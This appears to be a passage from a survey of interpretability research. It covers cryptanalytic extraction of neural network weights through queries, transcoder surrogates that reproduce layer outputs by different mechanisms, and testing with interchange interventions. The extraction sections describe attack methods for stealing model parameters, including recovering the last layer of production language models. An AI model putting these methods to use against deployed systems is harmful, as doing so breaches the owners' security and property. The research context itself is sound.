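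In the right-hand version, the reversed unit cancels the linear part until the bend, then switches off and leaves only the linear part. The jump in slope is the same in both versions. If we know that the network has just one hidden unit and no separate linear part, we can reject the right-hand version. In a larger network, however, the other active units supply a linear part around every bend, so we know where a unit switches but not on which side it is active until we work out how much of the slope comes from the rest of the network.

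In the counting network, the slope when s is very negative was enough to determine the signs. But the number of sign combinations doubles with each added unit, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

### Layer by layer

The same measurements work on deeper networks, as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives the network's raw output, calculated with 64-bit numbers. Their method recovers one layer at a time:

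1. Choose a random line through the input space and compare the slope at two points on it. If the slopes differ, a unit switches somewhere between them, and repeatedly halving the interval finds the bend.
2. At each bend, measure the jump in slope in every input direction. The jumps give the unit's input weights up to a common factor, and the position of the bend gives the bias.
3. Keep the weights that turn up at more than one bend. Two bends from the same first-layer unit give the same ratios, while bends from deeper units give inconsistent ones.
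4. Find the sign of each unit.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate its activations for any input, treat those activations as the inputs to the rest of the network, and start again on the next layer.

The output layer has no ReLU, so ordinary linear equations give its weights.

A single formula covers the measurement in step 2. At a bend x, for a small step ε in a direction Δ,

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = g × |w·Δ|

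where w is the list of the unit's input weights and g is the strength of its effect on the output. At the bend (5/3, 0) in the one-unit network, this gives 6 in the x₁ direction and 8 in the x₂ direction. The absolute value hides whether the two weights have the same sign, so we also step in both directions at once. The result is 14, which is 6 + 8, so the signs match. If the weights had been 3 and −4, it would have been 2.

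Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker cannot set a hidden layer's activations directly. At any given bend, about half of the previous layer's units are also inactive, which hides the weights on their outgoing connections. Carlini and colleagues therefore combined partial results from several bends of the same unit. Errors also grow with depth, from about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. To reduce these errors, the researchers used the partial copy to predict where a unit should switch, queried the network to find where it actually does, and corrected the weights.

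The attack finds a unit's sign by pushing the unit's total input slightly above and below zero without changing the other units in its layer. Only the push that turns the unit on changes the output. This test requires a lot of control over the layer, which an attacker usually lacks if the network widens after the input. For such networks, the attack has to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer with 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer with 256 has 2²⁵⁶.

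### Results from exact outputs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, trace the problem of recovering a network's parameters to work by Baum in 1991, and describe progress since then as relatively slow. The difficulty depends greatly on whether one can choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that deciding whether any three-unit network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

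Carlini and colleagues compared their method with those of Jagielski and colleagues and of Rolnick and Kording. In the table, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the original's for inputs between 0 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues: 300,000 queries, error 23 | 600,000 queries, error 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
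| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues: 1.2 million queries, error 34 | 3 million queries, error 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording: 4.2 million queries, error 0.09 | 66,000 queries, error 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Kording: failed in ten attempts | 140,000 queries, error 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | none | 230,000 queries, error 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | none | 370,000 queries, error 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

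Recovering the network with 100,480 parameters took less than an hour. No recovered weight was off by more than about 10⁻⁹, after allowing for symmetry. But the networks with more than one hidden layer were tiny, largely because of the search for signs.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced that search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. The method changes the input slightly, in a direction that strongly affects one unit and has little effect on the others. If the unit is active, the change passes through it and tends to alter the output more than if the unit is inactive. In a layer of 256 units, each of the other 255 changes by about a sixteenth as much as the target, so together they change the layer about as much as the target does. The total change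 is therefore only about 1.4 times as large when the target is active, and a single measurement can easily mislead. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured at 200 bends per unit and took the majority result.

They tested this on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. A computer with 256 processor cores found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. The test covered only sign recovery, not recovering all the parameters from scratch. Foerster and colleagues later found, in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, that the method commonly gets some signs wrong and that measuring at more bends often doesn't help. They suggested correcting the errors by trying different combinations of signs, which is practical if only a few signs are wrong.

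### Results from labels alone

Many services return only a label, but an attacker can still look for the decision boundary, where the label changes. The boundary can bend only where a unit switches and is straight everywhere else.

For example, suppose a classifier returns "yes" when

2ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + x₁ > 1

While the unit is inactive, the decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. At (1, 0.5) the unit switches on, and the boundary bends to follow the line 7x₁ + 8x₂ = 11. This bend gives one point on the line where the unit switches. A second bend caused by the same unit, say at (−1, 2), would determine that line, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, which gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common scale factor. An attacker therefore has to collect many bends and work out which ones belong to the same unit.

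*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) describes two early methods. The first, from 2024, needed exponential time and worked only on limited models. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others then published the second, which they said needed only polynomial time. But their implementation left out the time needed to match up the bends, which they estimated would take weeks if done naively.

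Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a much faster way to recover a network's weights from its labels alone. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs. They recovered the first layer's weights, up to sign, in about three minutes with 21 million queries, and the second layer's in 4.2 hours with 1.8 billion. They estimate that an earlier method would have taken about two months on the second layer. In the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 units in 6.6 hours with 4.9 billion queries, and went no further.

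Recovering parameters takes many more queries when a network returns only labels. The second layer has 4,160 parameters. Carlini and colleagues recovered a whole network of about that size from its raw outputs with only 370,000 queries. Recovery from labels took roughly 5,000 times as many, although the two networks differ in other ways.

### Is recovery from labels really polynomial?

Ito and colleagues dispute the claim that recovery from labels takes polynomial time. The claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries, but some units almost never switch. For example, if a unit in the second hidden layer computes

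p = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are first-layer activations, its total input is always at least 1, because ReLU activations are never negative. The unit is always active, so it causes no bend, and no number of queries will find one.

Ito and colleagues call such units persistent. They found that in trained networks with high accuracy, some units became exponentially harder to switch as depth increased. Ignoring even one persistent unit causes errors that can stop the attack, because later layers use its activation. Ignoring dead units does not cause these errors.

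Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already noticed that a unit might always be active, but thought it unimportant. They found such units only in untrained networks, and argued that the next layer's weights would absorb the effect of any that did occur, leaving a very close approximation to the original. They were working with raw outputs, and their evidence came from their own networks. The original claim about labels holds for networks in which every unit switches fairly often, but Ito and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that deep networks are generally like this.

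Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses bends from the next layer, which are easier to find. If a next-layer unit computes ReLU(2p − 5), then while p is active this equals ReLU(2a₁ + 2a₂ − 3). Its bends reveal those combined weights, which are enough to reproduce the outputs unless a unit classified as persistent switches off. Ito and colleagues calculate that this is exponentially unlikely.

The copy may have different parameters from the original network. For example, a persistent unit that computed a₁ + a₂ + 7, followed by ReLU(2p − 17), would have exactly the same effect. If a layer has several persistent units, the copy may also mix them differently, so that a unit in the copy has no single counterpart in the original. Recovering a network's function may therefore be practical even when recovering all its parameters is impossible. Anyone studying the copy's internals should check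 which units are persistent before drawing conclusions about them.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Since 2025, researchers have relaxed several of the assumptions behind these methods. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover a network's width and depth along with its weights. To find a layer's width, they guess that it has one unit, run part of the attack, and repeat with one more unit until the results fit. If a layer has three units and the guess is five, the weight lists recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, one for each nonexistent unit. To recognise the last hidden layer, they check how strongly a unit affects the output. In the last hidden layer this strength is the same everywhere, but in earlier layers it depends on which later units are active. They recovered a range of fully connected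 networks this way.

Each unit in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch of the image, and units that read different patches share the same weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this sharing to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels, in 12.7 hours and with 2.1 billion queries, assuming they knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed how to drop that assumption. The weights recovered for a unit are zero outside its patch, so the pattern of zeros shows how large the patch is and how far it moves between neighbouring units. They report recovering the exact architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

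Other activation functions need different methods. A PReLU unit multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. If the one-unit network used PReLU with a slope of 0.1, the slope of its output along the x₁ axis would be 0.6 before the bend and 6 after it. The jumps in slope along the two axes would be 5.4 and 7.2, still in the ratio 3:4. But checking which direction leaves the output unchanged would no longer reveal the unit's sign, because the output changes in both directions. Chen, Dong and colleagues found other ways to recover the sign and the slope together, and needed only a single processor core for their experiments. Their method also works when the network returns probabilities for only its few likeliest answers. It doesn't work on networks whose layers are much wider than the input, and they point out that the method of Carlini and colleagues has the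 same limitation. Smooth activation functions are a bigger obstacle because they have no bends.

Rounding is another obstacle, since many networks use 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each query by using all of a network's outputs. Suppose the one-unit network had a second output with a weight of −1 instead of 2. That output's slopes would jump by −3 and −4 at the bends, again in the ratio 3:4. Each output gives a separate estimate of the same ratio, so combining them reduces the effect of rounding. The improvement was clearest with 32-bit numbers.

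### Combining recovery with training

If an attacker can recover only some of a network's weights, training can fill in the rest. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues first recover the directions of units' weight vectors, then choose signs, estimate biases, and train a copy on the original network's labels while protecting the recovered weights. They acknowledge that their experiments were not realistic attacks, because they used the original's gradients, hidden activations and parameters at several stages.

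On Biswas and colleagues' two smallest artificial networks, the copies gave the same label as the original on between 98.9% and 99.9% of 5,000 held-out inputs. Agreement was only 56% and 58% on two classifiers of small photographs, though this was better than distillation alone. When they stopped using the original's weights to help choose each unit's sign, the signs became less accurate, but the copies still agreed closely with the original. A unit with the wrong sign is active where the original's unit is inactive, so anyone studying it would get its role backwards. Training can hide this error by adjusting the rest of the copy until the labels match.

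### How far this is from a language model

In 2024, Carlini and another group of colleagues recovered the last layer of some production language models. This layer turns a list of activations into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The list is much shorter than the set of tokens, so the scores from many prompts are combinations of a limited number of patterns. Counting the patterns gives the length of the list, and the patterns themselves give the layer's weights up to a change of coordinates. This method doesn't need bends in the network's function, but it works only because the layer's outputs are visible, so it can't be repeated on the layer before.

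Full recovery is a long way from reaching models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues needed about 30 queries per parameter for their network with 100,480 parameters. The 340-million-parameter model from 2019 that Jagielski and colleagues mention is about 3,400 times larger and would take about 10 billion queries at the same rate.

The methods for ReLU networks would fail on transformer language models even with unlimited queries, so the number of queries may not be the main difficulty. These methods find bends in a piecewise linear output by making tiny changes to the input, but a prompt is made of words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. A transformer's output is not piecewise linear, because attention blocks multiply activations together, and many language models also use smooth activation functions.

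### What a copy settles

If someone recovers a network's parameters exactly, up to symmetry, the copy has the same mechanism as the original, so there is no need to infer matching steps from matching outputs. An auditor without access to the original's internals can study the copy's instead.

But the copy is no easier to understand than the original network. Someone who recovers 100,480 parameters has 100,480 numbers without stated meanings. Network owners already have the exact weights, and they still want surrogates that people can understand.

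A perfect copy of the counting network would contain just two units, each with equal weights on both inputs, one bending at s = 0 and the other at s = 1. Whoever recovered it would still have to notice that, when the inputs are 0 or 1, one of the units counts how many are 1.

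## Surrogates that match every layer and still compute differently

Transcoders are easier to read than the original network, but they only approximate it. The argument for a shared mechanism is stronger for a transcoder than for a decision tree fitted to the network's labels, because a transcoder has to reproduce the output of a block inside the network as well as help produce the right final answer. But a surrogate can reproduce every block's output and still compute it by different steps.

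### Training a transcoder

In the design that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input x by calculating

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

TC(x) = Vz + k

where W and V are grids of weights and b and k are lists of biases. Each number in z is the activation of one unit, which researchers call a feature. A feature's weights in W determine which inputs activate it, and its weights in V determine what it adds to the output.

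Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large body of text. The first term is the squared difference between the block's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much sparsity is worth in lost accuracy. This sparsity penalty pushes most activations to zero. Neither term refers to the weights inside the block.

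Researchers often measure how much a model's next-word prediction error increases when transcoders replace its MLP blocks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced a single block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with a transcoder that had 32 of its 32,768 features active at a time. The model's error rose to that of a version trained on only 25% of the data. They expected the model to be unusable if every block were replaced with a rewritten one.

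Paulo and Belrose also tested how well one-sentence descriptions of the transcoder's features capture what it computes. They had another language model predict each feature's activation from its description. When they replaced every activation with its prediction, the original model did about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero. The descriptions may therefore leave out much of what the transcoder captures about the block.

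### Why matching each layer is a stronger test

A surrogate that only has to match final outputs can compute them in any way. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same sum as a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, but it would fail if it also had to produce the loop's running totals. Olah argues that requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. A transcoder has only one layer of ReLU units between a block's input and output, which also limits how much its calculation can differ from the block's.

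These constraints still leave transcoders some freedom. They have to match the blocks only on text like their training data, and they can break a block's computation into different steps than the block does. Olah built a small example in which a transcoder does this even though the correct solution is available to it.

### A feature the network does not have

Olah's network replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. It needs two ReLU units per number:

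yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. In the training data, each xᵢ is usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, with more zeros when the data are sparser. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly these units.

Olah then added a repeated data point, p, which has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

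p × ReLU(m(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output. The feature detects p and writes out p. The network has no such unit, since it treats each position separately and does nothing special with p. The transcoder's features for the first three positions also changed, tilting so that they stayed inactive on p.

The sparsity penalty explains why. With the correct solution, p activates three features, one for each 1, but with the memorising feature it activates only one. According to Olah, a transcoder can memorise a point that the network does not only if the point recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether such features appeared. Transcoders trained on ordinary text with a sparsity penalty could easily meet both conditions, because licence notices and other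 standard passages recur often.

Both mechanisms give the right outputs on p, but they respond differently to small changes to the input. Suppose m = 1 and b = 2, so the memorising feature has activation 1 on p. If we lower x₂ from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers y₂ to 0.9 and leaves y₁ and y₃ at 1. The memorising feature's activation falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs to 0.9.

A transcoder feature that memorises a data point is not always a mistake. Olah thinks language models very likely memorise some data points, and a good transcoder should have features for those. Someone who finds such a feature has to check the original network before concluding that the network memorised the data point.

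### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The example suggests training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the block does. A block's Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. For a ReLU layer, it combines the input and output weights of whichever units are active, and reordering or rescaling the units does not affect it. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

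‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah instead compares how the block and the transcoder respond to a small step in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. Adding this penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the first three positions stayed slightly tilted.

Olah calls the results preliminary and lists ways the remedy could fail. A transcoder could match the Jacobian without matching the mechanism by creating features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but still have steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable because of superposition. If the network spreads one feature over ten units that also help represent other features, the block's Jacobian will include small effects on those other features, which Olah regards as side effects that a transcoder should not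 copy.

### Features that write to many layers

A language model often repeats or strengthens the same information over several layers, and using a separate transcoder for each layer shows every repetition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

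Ameisen and colleagues avoid such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of block ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = V₁→ℓ z₁ + V₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Vℓ→ℓ zℓ

where z₁ is the list of feature activations at the first layer, and V₁→ℓ contains what those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared errors of all the blocks' outputs together, plus a sparsity penalty. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

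The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that appears with separate transcoders. There, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features was trained on an 18-layer language model. The resulting replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

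To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants and keeps the original model's attention patterns and some of its scaling factors. Its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the corrections would produce it however inaccurate the transcoder was. They make this point in the paper, and test the mechanism by changing activations.

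### Perturbing the original network

In one test, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The graph had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its rough size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the original model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The last-digit path was real, but the graph was not precise enough to predict both answers.

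In broader checks on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original network, and compared the resulting shifts in internal states. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

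The correlation shows that the graphs are useful for finding important features, but the growing errors make them less reliable for long chains of steps. Separate transcoders had comparable cosine similarities. Larger cross-layer transcoders approximated the network's activations better but predicted the effects of changes slightly worse, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a better match in mechanism.

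With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph's prediction in these tests, because it follows from the weights used to draw the graph. Only the indirect effects are informative. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed groups of features together, often had to push them well below zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Interchange interventions don't require choosing how far to push, because they use values that the network itself computed on another input.

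### Two steps become a lookup table

Ameisen and colleagues could not know for certain what mechanism their language models used. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a test on a network with a hand-built mechanism. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

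The network has two layers. The first calculates

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second calculates

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. If both XORs are true, the sum in the second layer is therefore 2 and i is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 1 and i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever became active. It used only eight first-layer features, which together worked as a lookup table. Each of four features detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the correct values of e, f, g, h and i directly. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding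 values.

The surrogate therefore has the right intermediate values but the wrong causal relations between them. In the network, e, f, g and h cause i, whereas in the surrogate the first-layer features cause all five. If we set e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer reads them, the network's i becomes 0 on every input, but the surrogate still gives i = 1 for the four true cases. When the researchers cut this connection in the network, the network stopped working. Separate transcoders trained on the same network did recover the two steps, and their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

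Matching every layer did not prevent this because training compares only the layers' outputs, not the values used to compute them. Separate transcoders have to calculate i from the second layer's input, while a cross-layer transcoder can calculate it from the original inputs.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for each feature is proportional to

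tanh(r × ‖V‖ × z)

where z is the feature's activation, r is a constant, and ‖V‖ is the length of everything the feature writes to all layers, joined into one long list. Joining the lists makes extra layers cheap. Suppose a feature writes a list of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined list has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each wrote to one layer would have lengths adding up to 4. Some cross-layer transcoders instead limit the number of active features and don't penalise length, which makes the extra layers free.

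When the answer is true, the lookup table needs only one active feature, while a two-step account needs at least one in each layer. Both give perfect outputs, so the penalty favours the lookup table.

Shallow calculations usually need far more units than deep ones, and the researchers accept that lookup tables may be impossible for larger problems. Each XOR is true for two combinations of its inputs, so a table that checks whether 10 XORs are all true would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, and one that checks 20 would need more than a million. But the penalty counts the features active on each input, not the total number available, so a large transcoder can still use a table for anything that takes few enough entries.

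### An input outside the table

When the researchers posted their work online, one reader asked them for an input on which the surrogate and the network give very different outputs, and suggested a number other than 1 or −1.

When a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the first layer gives e = 2 and f = g = h = 0, so the second gives i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The network outputs 1, which means true, although c and d are equal and only one XOR holds. Anyone who understood the two steps could have predicted this mistake, because the second layer only adds up its inputs, and one large value can equal the sum of two small ones.

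The surrogate's answer depends on details that training leaves open. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the four features for true inputs checks its own combination of signs, and that the one for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1 computes

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This table is right on all 16 inputs and gives 0 on the new one. If each feature instead computed half of ReLU(a − b + c − d − 2), with the signs changed for the other three, the table would still be right on all 16 inputs, so the training data cannot distinguish the two tables. On the new input, two features would each contribute ½, and the output would be 1.

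The researchers agreed that testing other inputs was worthwhile but disagreed with the reader's view that faithfulness is really about such inputs, since two programs can multiply all numbers correctly by different methods. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and which uses of a surrogate need more than that is a separate question.

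Another reader asked whether a surrogate with one layer of features could be faithful, since a single MLP layer could do the whole task. The researchers replied that it could not, however well it reproduced the outputs, because the real mechanism has two steps. They also said that one layer could reproduce the outputs perfectly everywhere, which is true of the 16 inputs but not of all real-valued inputs. When c = d, the network's output bends at a − b = 2, and the bend stays there until c − d reaches 1. When c − d = 1.5, the bend is at a − b = 1.5. With one layer, every bend follows a complete straight line, so a bend along a − b = 2 could not shift once c − d passes 1. The two-step mechanism therefore does affect the outputs in a way that one layer cannot reproduce, but only on inputs that the transcoder never received.

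### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers looked for similar shortcuts in GPT-2 small. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders in nearly the same way, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

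They also traced predictions by Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, on a few dozen prompts, using transcoders that others had trained. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the influence on the most likely next word came from features in the first two layers. In the graphs from separate transcoders, the influence built up steadily with depth.

These patterns fit the explanation, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder could produce them too. It is meant to represent repeated information once, at the layer where it first appears, which would also move features towards the early layers. The researchers acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

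Their most detailed example concerns the MIT licence, a standard notice in a great deal of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". In the separate transcoders, two groups of features added to this prediction, one for forms of the word "sell" and another for present-tense verbs. The verb features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

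The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph ran mostly from features for individual words in the first two layers to the output, which suggests that the model had simply memorised the licence. The separate transcoders suggest that general knowledge of grammar also contributes. The suppression experiment favours this explanation, because it changed the grammar of both the memorised and the invented text. The researchers concede that they don't know the true mechanism, and that the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the separate transcoders.

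In the online discussion, a reader suggested that the transcoder had merely missed one feature in this case. The researchers replied that missing intermediate features was their point, and that the sparsity penalty encourages it, but they agreed that they needed more cases. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also found hints that sparse surrogates may divide up a mechanism differently, although it found evidence that cross-layer transcoders can discover interesting structure.

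The researchers proposed, but had not tried, a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to, so that writing to four layers would be penalized about four times as much as writing to one. Another reader reported that a similar penalty on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, an open language model, made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers. This result was informal, but it suggests that the smaller penalty on joined lists may not be the main reason for the imbalance.

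### Surrogates that mix with the original

Some newer designs train a surrogate to work in combination with parts of the original network. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied what changed when developers trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to write out long chains of reasoning. At each layer, they kept the earlier model's MLP block and added a transcoder for the difference between that block and the reasoning model's:

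MLP_earlier(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

They call these transcoders adapters. The surrogate consists of the earlier model's blocks, the adapters, and the reasoning model's attention.

Hu and colleagues include a bridging loss in training. It takes one model's internal state partway through a calculation, feeds it into the other model's remaining layers, and penalises changes in the final output. They apply it in both directions. When they trained an adapter without this loss, the surrogate's internal states were still close to the reasoning model's by squared error, but exchanging some of the layers changed the output much more than it did with the loss. Internal states can therefore be close by squared error and still differ in ways that matter to later layers.

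Each adapter reads and writes at a single layer, so it cannot skip a step as a cross-layer transcoder can. It could still divide the work within that layer differently, so Hu and colleagues tested one of their findings on the reasoning model itself. They had traced the model's tendency to write words such as "wait" to about 5,600 of the adapters' 229,000 features. Some of these promote such words, and others respond to fixed parts of the prompt's format. Removing these features from the surrogate cut the average response from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500.

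The reasoning model has no adapter features to remove, so adapters were added to counteract the same features, at half strength because full strength made the output incoherent. This also shortened the model's responses and slightly reduced its accuracy. The result is good evidence that these directions affect hesitation in the reasoning model, but weaker evidence that the model hesitates by the exact steps in the surrogate.

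In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use a complete transformer with mostly zero weights as the surrogate. Their sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, so each unit has few connections to trace. To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with bridges that convert the activations of either model into those of the other before each attention and MLP block. They also run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model to keep the hybrids' outputs close to the dense model's. In principle, researchers can make a change in the sparse model and use the bridges to test the same change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

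Even without a bridge, a sparse model can suggest tests for dense models. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model trained on Python code predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and another applies a threshold to that average to detect nesting, so adding items to the list should lower the average. The sparse model did fail on longer nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because Gao and colleagues had predicted this unusual error from the sparse model's mechanism, the dense models' failure is better evidence of a similar mechanism than agreement on ordinary lists would be. But other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists, so the failure alone does not show that a dense model computes an average.

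## Testing mechanism by swapping internal states

In an interchange intervention, a tester runs a network on a source input and records some of its activations. The tester then runs the network on a base input, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish the calculation. Darade and Thorat used this kind of swap to show that one position in their digit-finding networks passes on the identity of the digit to find.

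These swaps can test for causal abstraction, the relation in which a simple algorithm's variables map onto a network's internal states so that interventions on either have matching effects. The tester needs an algorithm and an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network's internal state that carries each variable. The tester then checks the algorithm's prediction for every swap against the network's output.

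### One swap, worked through

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is

y = ((a = b) = (c = d))

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists have used the task to study reasoning about relations. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether a = b and whether c = d, and then compares them.

On the base input (1, 1, 2, 3), a = b is true and c = d is false, so the answer is false. On the source input (4, 5, 6, 6), a = b is false and c = d is true, so the answer is also false. If we run the algorithm on the base input but give the variable a = b its value from the source, both variables are false, so the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer from false to true.

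Suppose a tester thinks that eight units in the network's first layer carry the variable a = b. The tester copies those units' activations from the source run into the base run. If the answer changes from false to true, the network has passed this test. If the eight units had no influence, the answer would stay false. Swapping the whole layer would also give false, because the network would then finish the calculation for the source.

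Input-output fidelity is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input. The swap then replaces each activation with itself, and the test only compares ordinary answers. Other pairs can put the network in states that no input produces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two units that compute

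h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and an answer that is true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. For inputs of 0 or 1, this is logical AND, and the network is right on all four. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether x₁ is 1 and another for whether x₂ is 1, carried by h₁ and h₂. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping h₁ gives 0.45 and 0.5. No input produces this pair, since (1, 1) gives 0.5 and 0.55. The algorithm predicts true, but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers false. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests, and the network fails six of them.

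### The formal condition

Let τ be the function that turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, using the alignment map. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

τ(N(x, I)) = A(τ(x), τ(I))

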